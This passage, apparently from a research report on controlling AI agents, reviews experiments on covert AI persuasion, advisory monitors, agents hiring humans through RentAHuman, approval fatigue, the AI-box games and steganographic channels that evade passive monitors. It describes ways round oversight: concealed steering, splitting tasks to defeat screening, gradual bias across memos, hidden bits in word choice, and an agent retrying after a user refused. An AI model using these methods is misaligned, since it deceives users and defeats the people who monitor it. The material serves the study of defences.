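| Search engine lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

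Replacing a search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was told to persuade. The warning and labels lowered its success by 5.7 points, a drop that Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the chatbot still did far better than neutral promotion, and few participants noticed. People whom a chatbot had talked into choosing a book did not give it up more readily than others. When participants could exchange their book for a dollar, between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, learning the truth then reduced the share who kept the book by about five points.

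### How much of this happens outside an experiment?

Participants in these studies were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss a set topic or complete a set task. In ordinary use, people may never raise the topic that an AI wants to influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test this. They paid registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks, and after four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

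- One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical vote for a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

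Part of the reason is that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But the estimated effect on people the argument did reach was still only 0.068. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Users in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

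Persuasive effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. The models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Measured opinions can also predict behaviour poorly. The same researchers cite earlier work in which AI persuasion's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at prompting political action. Their donation test and the bookshop experiment measured real choices, but only a pound or an inexpensive book was at stake.

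Evidence on personalisation is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the user added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. In the bookshop, personalised pitches were associated with more sales, but may not have caused them, because the chatbots chose when to personalise. Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message from a model. In a small sample of 84 conversations, about half of the people barely changed their belief. The others shifted substantially early on, then moved partly back towards their original belief.

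Velez and colleagues' field experiment seems the best guide to what a company could achieve by secretly adjusting a general chatbot. The chatbot had a deliberately restrained instruction and no special training in persuasion, so a determined company might achieve more. The purchasing agent's situation differs because the manager has to read its memo, which is about the decision at hand. The manager may also act on the memo the same day, so a belief that fades within a month can still lead to a three-year contract. But a manager probably knows more about suppliers than a volunteer knows about a randomly chosen policy, and has to answer for the result. None of these experiments tested professionals making decisions in their own jobs.

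### A monitor that warns the reader

Blocking persuasive text would also block much useful advice, so *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests an advisory monitor instead. The monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation as it happens. After each message from the first model, it either stays silent or privately warns the user. It cannot block or edit anything, and it doesn't see the first model's private reasoning.

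The monitor is instructed to step in when it sees clear manipulation tactics (such as false urgency or guilt), suspicious claims, growing pressure after the user resists, attempts to get around normal procedures, or signs that the user is giving way inappropriately. It must stay silent if a request looks routine or its concern is speculative. Each warning includes a risk level, a short explanation and one concrete action.

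The main experiment had 120 participants, some with the monitor and some without. Each person made four decisions with help from an AI. In two, chosen at random, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the other two it gave honest help. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the monitor was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adversary achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without the monitor and 30.4% of the time with it.

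| Decision | Adversary's goal | Change in its success | What happened with honest help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Get the weaker candidate hired | −19 points | The monitor mistook discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| File access | Get access to the user's whole home folder | −39 points | Users often offered narrower access |
| Board pitch | Promote a bold plan with a worse likely payoff | −38 points | Users chose the better plan more often |
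| Investment | Sell a fund with high broker fees | −45 points | The monitor treated advice about expected returns as possible manipulation |

The reduction for hiring was not statistically significant. When the adviser was honest, the monitor also lowered the rate of good decisions by 8.6 points overall. In one false alarm, the honest adviser raised doubts about a candidate the user preferred, and the monitor warned that the adviser was trying to overturn the user's decision, although a good adviser sometimes has to do that.

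Wachowiak and colleagues then ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the users. In one scenario, an AI in a sandbox tries to persuade its safety operator to give it internet access. The monitor reduced the adversary's success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also reduced the success of honest agents by 14.8 points. Even a monitor no more capable than the simulated user brought the adversary's success down to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for a monitor as capable as the adversary. A fixed notice of risk, without the explanation in the full warning, left the adversary's success 23 points higher.

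Wachowiak and colleagues warn against using the simulations to estimate how people would behave, because the simulated users followed the monitor's advice much more closely than real users did. Still, weak monitors helped in the simulations, and a somewhat weaker monitor helped real people. This is encouraging, because a monitor may be able to protect readers without being as capable as the most capable persuader.

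Whether such a monitor is worth using depends on how often the AI is an adversary, which was half the time in the experiment. The monitor prevented about 35 bad decisions per 100 adversarial conversations, but also about 8.6 good decisions per 100 honest ones. If a bad decision and a lost good one are equally harmful, the monitor does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of conversations are adversarial. If a successful manipulation is ten times as harmful as a lost good decision, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A firm might therefore use the monitor for large contracts and requests for access, but not for routine memos.

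The adversary's general instructions also did not mention a monitor, so the experiment provides little evidence about an adversary that writes to avoid one. The bookshop results suggest that concealment could work. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots were less persuasive when they had to hide what they were doing, but still sold sponsored books to 40.7% of participants.

### Why reading every message is not enough

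The advisory monitor was always invoked, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, and it could examine every message, but the adversary still succeeded in almost a third of cases. The monitor may have missed the manipulation in some of these cases, which would make them cases of unrecognised content. It may also have warned some users correctly, only for them to go ahead anyway. That would be an onward effect, since the monitor had no power over the user's decision.

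A better model could catch more manipulation, but text alone limits what any monitor can detect. Suppose two purchasing agents write the same memo: "This supplier is 8% cheaper, delivers in two days, and already serves three of our branches." All three statements are true. The first agent checked everything and found no problems. The second found a record of late deliveries at the busiest time of year and left it out. A monitor that sees only the memo has the same input in both cases, so it must either block both agents, including the honest one, or let both through.

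If the firm gave the monitor the delivery records, the monitor would catch this omission. To catch omissions in general, it would need every fact that bears on the decision and a way to judge which ones the manager should hear about, so it would have to redo much of the purchasing agent's job. The monitor could also read the agent's private reasoning, but this helps only if the agent writes down its decision to leave something out.

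The experiments suggest that selective emphasis persuades effectively. In the bookshop, fabrication was rare. The strongest predictors of a sponsored sale were caveats about the other books, followed by flat, brief descriptions of them. Salvi and colleagues did not control when the chatbots used these techniques, so the link may not be causal. A monitor that checks sentences one at a time could miss both techniques, because a caveat about a competing book may be fair, and no single sentence in a brief description shows that the chatbot wrote 67 more words about the sponsored book.

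Fact-checking would remove only part of the influence. In the most persuasive conditions of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. A perfect fact-checker would delete about seven claims and leave about 16. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so, as a rough guess, removing seven might reduce the effect from 15.9 points to 14. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

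A monitor could look for persuasive techniques instead of falsehoods, but it would find them almost everywhere. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice. Although nobody had told the models to persuade, an automated classifier found at least one of 40 persuasive techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common were appeals to logic, in 68.9% of replies, and framing, in 34.3%. By the same measure, 63.4% of popular human answers on Reddit contained a technique. The study did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. A filter using this taxonomy would inevitably flag a lot of good advice, because the taxonomy includes appeals to logic. Even the two experts who labelled a sample of the models' replies agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.597 per technique,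 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An agent can also spread its influence over many messages, each harmless on its own. Suppose the manager starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a supplier is the best choice, or odds of 1 to 4. Each month the agent sends a memo with a true piece of good news about the supplier, and each memo multiplies the odds by 1.3. The first memo raises the manager's estimate to about 25%, too small a change for a monitor to flag. After ten memos the odds have grown by 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14 times, and the estimate is about 78%. The manager has reasoned correctly about each piece of news, but has not allowed for the bad news that the agent never sent.

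This calculation assumes that the manager remembers every memo and gives each one full weight. In seven weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, the effect of hidden persuasion did not clearly grow. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no further. Moore's participants shifted early, then drifted back. The evidence for slow accumulation is therefore weak so far, although the field experiment's doses were small and occasional, and a stream of memos on one supplier would be larger and more frequent.

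A monitor that keeps a history can watch for steering that accumulates over time. Wachowiak's monitor read whole conversations, so it could detect pressure building over several turns. A firm's monitor could keep a year of memos and count how many favour the same supplier. A high count would not prove steering, though, because an honest agent would also keep recommending the best supplier.

Comparing runs works better here than monitoring a single run, because checking for noninterference requires a comparison. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for answers that become more political. A firm could similarly give copies of its purchasing agent the same supplier files with the names swapped, then check whether the recommendation follows the name instead of the price and delivery record. The test would miss a bias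 towards some other feature, such as long contracts, and an agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

### If models become much more persuasive

The models in these experiments beat expert debaters by a few points. Proposals for handling a model that is mildly superhuman at persuasion assume that neither people nor software can reliably detect what it is doing, that it needs time to win someone over, and that a person it has persuaded cannot persuade others as well as it can. Under these assumptions, developers would do better to restrict the conversation than to judge its content.

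A weaker model could rephrase everything the stronger one writes, which could remove carefully chosen wording and emotional pressure. But an accurate paraphrase would still omit any facts the stronger model left out. The weaker model could also rephrase what people write, so that the stronger one learns less about them. This might not achieve much with current models, because personalisation has added little in experiments so far.

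Developers could also limit the pace, for example to one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour. There is some evidence that this would help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting both the speed and length of models' messages reduced their effect by 4.2 points. But the models were still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. A stricter option is to allow only certain kinds of output, such as computer code or mathematical proofs. A proof won't persuade anyone of anything false if a computer checks every step, but an agent limited to proofs could not do tasks such as recommending a supplier.

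Researchers can't easily tell whether such measures would work, because they have no superhuman persuader to test them against. They could train a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for a person. However, Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models make poor stand-ins. When another model rated how human the changes in belief looked, real people scored 80 out of 100 and simulated ones about 65. The strong model might learn tricks that work only on other models, and a defence against those tricks might not protect people.

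The remaining proposals accept that the model may persuade someone and try to limit what that person can do. A developer would let only a few designated staff talk to a newly trained model. They would work in pairs of people with different backgrounds and would have no power to change code or grant access. The model would keep no long-term memory of them. Like the second signature on the firm's bank account, this approach restricts the action instead of the message. It fails if the designated staff can talk a colleague who has access into using it.

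## What happens when people act for an agent or approve its actions?

An agent can pay people to act for it instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and other work. An agent can reach the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools, so it can hire someone with a tool call. The purchasing agent could hire a stranger to photograph a supplier's warehouse or telephone a competitor. People also serve as monitors, because many agents ask a user to approve their actions.

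### People as an agent's hands

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 job postings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. The median offer was $25 per worker, excluding two joke postings. Ninety-nine postings (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, either MCP or an API key, which is a credential that lets a program use the site without a browser.

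A programmatic posting may come from a person's short script or from a supervised agent that uses MCP, rather than from an autonomous AI. The figure may also be too low, because a program that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor. Some postings did show clear signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another system's postings asked workers to call a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where software collected it. These signs suggest that software posted the jobs, but they don't show whether a person or an AI chose the goal.

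Workers have even less information. The site labelled the customer "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 programmatic ones, and one account posted under three names. Workers also see only their own instructions, so someone who phones the library can't tell whether the answer will be used to write a visitors' guide or plan a burglary.

Customers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places advertised in these postings, but a customer can get work done without formally hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid. An agent that obtained work this way would issue no payment order, so the firm's payment gate would have nothing to check.

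By its own account, the site has grown since then. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. In December 2026, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. These figures don't show how many jobs were completed.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening could catch abuse. They wrote seven rules based on signs such as requests to create accounts, contact details outside the site, or many low-paid places for the same task. The rules flagged 52 postings, 51 of which the researchers classed as abusive. However, they tested the rules on postings they had already studied, so the rules may be less accurate on new ones. Their breakdown by type of abuse also adds up to only 35, so the true number of abusive postings is unclear.

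The labels required some guesswork. One posting that both researchers marked as a security concern asked for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. It may have been a test of sending a stranger to a named person at a set time, or an ordinary request for a drink.

### How a divided task gets past a check

Mehta and Deshkumar concede that a customer could evade these rules by rewording a posting or splitting it up. Suppose a rule flags any posting with 50 or more cheap places. A customer who wants 100 fake email accounts could post ten jobs for ten workers each, and the rule would flag none of them. If the site adds up each customer's postings, the customer can open ten accounts. If it looks for repeated wording, the customer can use a language model to write ten different descriptions at almost no cost.

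A plan is even harder to detect when its parts don't resemble each other. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that helps a user rob a bank by hiring people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the user to pick locks. People also hire others for each of these jobs for innocent reasons. As with the two identical memos, a monitor that sees only the van request cannot distinguish a robber from someone who is moving house.

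Requests that look harmless separately can be suspicious in combination. Suppose that in a given week one customer in 1,000 rents a van and one in 10,000 books a lock-picking lesson. If the two are unrelated, only one customer in 10 million would do both by chance. A monitor that can link both requests to the same customer therefore provides good reason to investigate. But the agent can post one job on RentAHuman and the other on a different site, so that neither site has a record of both.

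A monitor at the agent's own exits is better placed because all of the agent's requests pass through it. It can keep a history of requests and refuse any that would complete a forbidden combination. The rule it enforces is a safety property in Schneider's sense. The monitor still has to recognise the combination, and it can't observe the whole plan if several agents under different owners share the work. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a scheme in which one worker creates verified accounts and another, who never needs to meet the first, poses as the accounts' owner in professional settings.

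Hired people also weaken protections on the resource itself. Many online services block automated abuse by requiring a phone number, an identity document or other evidence of a real person. Five postings asked workers to register with cryptocurrency or financial platforms through referral links and complete the identity checks. A worker with a genuine passport passes such a check, even if a program controls the account afterwards.

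### How carefully do people approve an agent's actions?

The simplest way to keep a person in control is to have the agent ask before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

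Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

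Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue clearly matters, but it doesn't fully explain the misses, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The test cannot separate these causes, but it suggests that adding human approval to the automated check would have achieved little. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

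The company published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers were also working in a test environment, and an engineer with a real database at risk might read more carefully. Evidence from real use is consistent with these results but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

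Many users also turn off permission requests, which violates Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have told the agent not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Even when a user reads the request, it may not tell them enough to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a user asked to approve "python3 setup.py" sees the script's name but not what its code will do. Because the analysis covered only reports of mishandled files, it doesn't show how often human review works.

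Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had meant to set. Trying another approach is often useful, since an agent may find a way to finish the job without sensitive data. But a user who rejects a command may be objecting to the goal, and a permission system that records only the rejected command won't capture that objection.

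Users might judge approval requests better if they received fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduces requests by 84%. A session with 60 requests would then have about ten, which might keep the user's detection rate closer to 17% than to 5%, though even 17% is poor for a monitor.

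Users can also approve a plan instead of every step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read the plans. But they may be rejecting plans that are clumsy rather than dangerous, and nobody has tested plan approval with a planted danger in the same way. Plan approval also needs a mechanism that checks whether each later step belongs to the plan.

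Commercial products mostly offer a cruder choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five of them and found that users often had to choose between frequent requests and review by a language model that they had little or no control over. Anthropic's automated check is such a model. Its 89% is far better than the testers' score, but it still lets through one dangerous command in nine and nobody can analyse it completely, so it is not a reference monitor. It also hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which is when the agent has repeatedly asked for things that the check considers unsafe.

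### The AI-box games

The idea that a person could fail as a gatekeeper long predates coding agents. Around 2002, people who worried about superintelligence debated whether developers could safely keep one in a sealed computer and communicate with it only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a superintelligence would talk someone into letting it out. Others replied that they could just keep saying no.

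Yudkowsky proposed a role-play to test this, with himself as the AI and a sceptic as the gatekeeper. He would pay any gatekeeper who refused to let him out. He played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two, and stopped.

The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or trick them into typing the words that release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal what happened without the other's consent.

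As a result, outsiders know who won but not why. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no special trick. His stated policy was to play people who advocated boxing an AI and could not imagine one persuading them, so they were not a typical sample. They also knew that no dangerous AI was waiting to get out, so they had little to lose by giving in. A forum user called Tuxedage later reported winning a game as the AI, which at least shows that the result did not depend on one player. Yudkowsky described his own results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

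The rules also made the AI's task harder in one respect, because only one gatekeeper could release it. Yudkowsky noted that with lax security, a real AI might only have to persuade a night janitor with a mobile phone. He suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but did not run them, so the games provide no evidence about whether requiring several people to agree would help.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) nevertheless took the games as a sign that developers should not let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence. At a still higher level, they advised treating even its log files with great care. They accepted that restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would make it much less useful. This advice may be sensible, but a handful of secret games can't show where either level lies. The controlled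 experiments on persuasion are better evidence of how far text moves people, although they mostly measured changes in opinion, not whether a gatekeeper would disobey a firm instruction to refuse.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same researchers, raises the possibility that a person might release an AI without deciding to, which the games excluded. For example, plugging in a cable can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what it connects. The guidelines recommend that only a few screened and trained people deal with the AI directly, but warn that those people could face extremely clever trickery.

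More practically, they also propose testing supervisors with varied drills. Anthropic's planted command worked much like a drill. The firm with the purchasing agent could do the same by slipping a few improper orders into its approval queue and counting how many the manager catches.

### Trusted or confined

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. A stricter approach to the people who deal with an agent would apply the same rule to them, so the firm must either trust anyone who receives the agent's output or constrain that person's actions.

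Lampson called a program trusted if it will not leak the customer's data or help a confined program leak it. If we extend this definition to other kinds of harm, a trusted person will neither cause the harm that the monitor is meant to prevent nor help the agent cause it. The second condition is hard to meet because even honest people can fail it. An honest manager who signs a bad contract after reading a slanted memo has helped the agent, and so has an honest worker who phones the library for a burglar.

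Trust also depends on the task. The firm might trust the manager to judge a plan when there is time to think, but not to spot the one dangerous command among 60. Saying that there is a human in the loop is therefore not enough without also saying what the human sees, how often, and with what success.

If the firm can't trust someone, it has to confine them. A confined program keeps no memory between calls, but a manager remembers the memo after work and may mention it to a colleague next week. Unless the firm seals people in with the machine, it can only limit what they are able to do. Lampson observed that confinement constrains a program while it runs and isn't a fixed property of the program. Similarly, an engineer could give up the power to change production systems during weeks spent talking to an untrusted agent, and get it back later.

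The rule then extends to everyone reached through conversation. Suppose the manager can't pay anyone without a second signature but can still talk freely. The manager discusses the memo with five colleagues, each of them talks to five more people, and those 25 do the same. If nobody hears it twice, it reaches 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 people in three steps, all of whom the firm must trust or confine. In practice the firm can't follow the conversation that far, but it can protect the few things that matter, such as the bank account, so that none of the 155 can do serious damage alone.

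Workers on RentAHuman satisfy neither half of the rule, because the firm doesn't know them and has no control over what they do after a job. Applying transitivity strictly would forbid the purchasing agent from using the site. A looser policy might let it hire from a list of known contractors for a few kinds of errand. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that agent software should block high-risk kinds of hiring unless a person explicitly approves them. This is reasonable if such requests are rare, but the approver may be no more attentive than Anthropic's testers if they become routine.

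### What judgement, law and liability add

Treating people as components in a security design overlooks their ability to notice that a request is odd, ask what it is for, or refuse to carry it out. Unlike software, they can also go to prison, lose their jobs or have to pay damages. On this view, an agent that acts through people is safer than one that acts directly, because each person is an extra check.

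People's judgement provides a check when they know what they are part of. A contractor who sees the whole plan for a robbery will probably refuse to help. But whoever divides the task also decides what each worker learns, and a worker who is only asked to rent a van has no reason to object. A person approving a command they can't read is in much the same position.

Ignorance can also protect people from criminal liability. Krook, writing mainly about English law, explains the doctrine of the innocent agent. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she didn't know about the poison. A hired worker who knows nothing of the crime has the same defence, but one who suspects the truth and avoids asking may not, because wilful ignorance can count as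 guilty knowledge.

In Saunders's case, the law could hold the person who made the plan responsible. Krook asks what happens if the planner is an AI. In his example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent hires people who unwittingly set up a pyramid scheme. The user did not intend the scheme, the developer did not foresee it, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. He assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, he finds the party clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, while in the other ten liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence.

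The count of nine overstates the gap. Five of the 20 outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which current law can't convict in any scenario. For the users, developers and workers, liability is more often uncertain than absent. The cases are also hypothetical and judged under criminal law, so the count doesn't measure how often victims would go uncompensated in civil court. Still, the count is evidence that involving a person doesn't guarantee that someone will be held responsible for the harm.

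A real case shows a similar gap when an AI encourages a crime. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it called the idea "very wise". A judge found that this encouragement was part of why he acted. Krook argues that a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts have treated even brief words of approval as enough. The court punished Chail but did not decide whether anyone was responsible for the chatbot's part.

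Liability can still give a company reason to trust some people more than others. The manager knows who employs them and that their signature is on the contract, and they could lose their job over it. They therefore have a reason to read the memo carefully, though they may still misjudge it. Liability doesn't deter a worker who believes the errand is innocent, and it does little to deter a customer whom the police can't identify. It also works mostly after the action, whereas a reference monitor has to stop the action beforehand.

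Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Users would then have a reason to restrict which jobs their agents can hand out. The rule could be harsh for workers, who would have to find out what an errand is for on a site that labelled nearly every customer "human" and showed them only their own part of the job.

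## Can a monitor remove messages hidden in permitted outputs?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an output that looks ordinary. Unlike encryption, which conceals a message's contents, steganography conceals that there is a message at all, which makes it the clearest case of unrecognised content for a monitor. For example, a manager can read a memo carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and still pass on a hidden message meant for somebody else.

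### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons presented the standard example of this problem in 1983 and published it the following year. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything that looks like a code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that seem innocent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) still introduces the field with this example.

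Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who defined the reference monitor) writes in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that Simmons had arms-treaty verification in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to check compliance. A sensor might be allowed to report how many missiles a site held but not where they were, so each country had to determine whether the other's equipment could hide the location in its permitted reports. A firm with a purchasing agent is in a similar position because it needs the agent's memos but cannot fully inspect the agent.

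A passive warden reads each letter and either delivers or stops it. An active warden also changes letters before delivering them. The advisory monitor that warned users of manipulation was passive, since it could not edit anything.

### How much can a memo hide?

Suppose the purchasing agent's memo has 20 places where four wordings would do equally well, such as "about", "roughly", "around" and "approximately". Each choice can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the memo can carry 20 × 2 = 40 bits. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, versions of the memo, and the manager would learn the same thing from each. A supplier who knew which bits each wording stood for could learn any budget up to about €11 billion, to the nearest cent.

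If an output has only one acceptable form, it carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of hidden information, because a model that answers correctly has no choice in what to write. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mathematical problem with one solution and a fixed way of writing it.

Most outputs fall between these cases. Ross Anderson puts the upper limit on hidden information at H(E) − H(M), where H(E) is the entropy of the acceptable texts and H(M) is the entropy of the messages they openly convey. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify one item from a set, given each item's probability. If the manager already knows what the memo will recommend, H(M) is 0 and all 40 bits are available for hiding.

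The full 40 bits are available only if the four wordings are equally common. Suppose honest agents use one wording 85% of the time at each place and the other three 5% of the time each. An ordinary memo then contains about three rare wordings. A memo that used all four equally often would contain about 15, and a warden who counted them would notice. To avoid detection, the agent has to match the usual frequencies, which lowers the limit to about 0.85 bits per place, or 17 bits per memo.

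### When the warden sees everything and detects nothing

Christian Cachin turned this idea into a definition. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest sender produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message produces it. The hiding is perfectly secure if Q(x) = P(x) for every x. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* describes this as the counterpart of Claude Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy in cryptography. Cachin measured how far a scheme falls short of perfect security by relative entropy, the sum of P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)) over all texts, which is zero only when P and Q are identical.

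Under perfect security, no test on the text can distinguish memos with hidden messages from ordinary ones. Suppose one memo in 100 has a hidden message, and the warden's test flags 1% of ordinary memos. Because the distributions match, the test also flags 1% of the memos with hidden messages, so a flagged memo still has a 1 in 100 chance of containing one. More skill or computing power would not help the warden, and neither would an archive of old memos if the distributions also match for whole sequences of memos.

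It is less certain that anyone can do this with real text, because the sender has to know how ordinary messages are distributed. Ross Anderson pointed out that the warden's model of that distribution might be better than the prisoners'.

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced "no warden" with "no warden who has a realistic amount of computing time". They define security through a game. The warden knows the method of hiding, the distribution of ordinary messages and everything that Alice has sent before, and may even choose what Alice is to hide. The warden lacks only a secret key that Alice and Bob share. The warden then receives either messages with hidden content or ordinary ones and has to say which. The warden's advantage is

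|Pr(says "hidden" when there is hidden content) − Pr(says "hidden" when there is none)|.

The hiding is secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient warden. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure hiding is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and Alice can sample ordinary messages. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist. The ordinary messages must also vary, because a message that can take only one form can't carry hidden information.

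For Lampson's covert channels, a US Department of Defense guide recommended that engineers limit the capacity of any channel that is impractical to close and audit the system for signs of its use. Hopper and colleagues' proof shows that, under their conditions, an auditor with complete records may find nothing, so of the two measures, only the capacity limit offers dependable protection.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that sufficiently capable AI agents can build channels that a passive monitor with realistic computing power cannot detect in practice.

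Comparing runs, which exposed the €501 order, also becomes less useful. Over many memos, each wording could appear just as often when the hidden budget was large as when it was small. A firm that controlled all the agent's random choices could rerun a single memo with a different budget and see whether the wording changed. But an honest model's wording also tends to change when its input does, so a change would prove little.

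### Judging a message by what its reader does

A further problem for the warden is that nobody knows a language model's ordinary distribution. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that the usual approach is circular here. To describe how a model writes when it is hiding nothing, an investigator needs texts from that model that are known to hide nothing, and identifying those is the original problem. A sample from another model may not help, because normal output differs between models and training methods. Judging texts by their oddness can miss hidden content that reads normally and flag strange wording that is a harmless product of training.

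They propose looking at decisions instead. A hidden message is useful only if it helps somebody do something, and it helps a reader who knows the code more than one who doesn't. Their test therefore gives the same message to a receiver that may know the code and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it.

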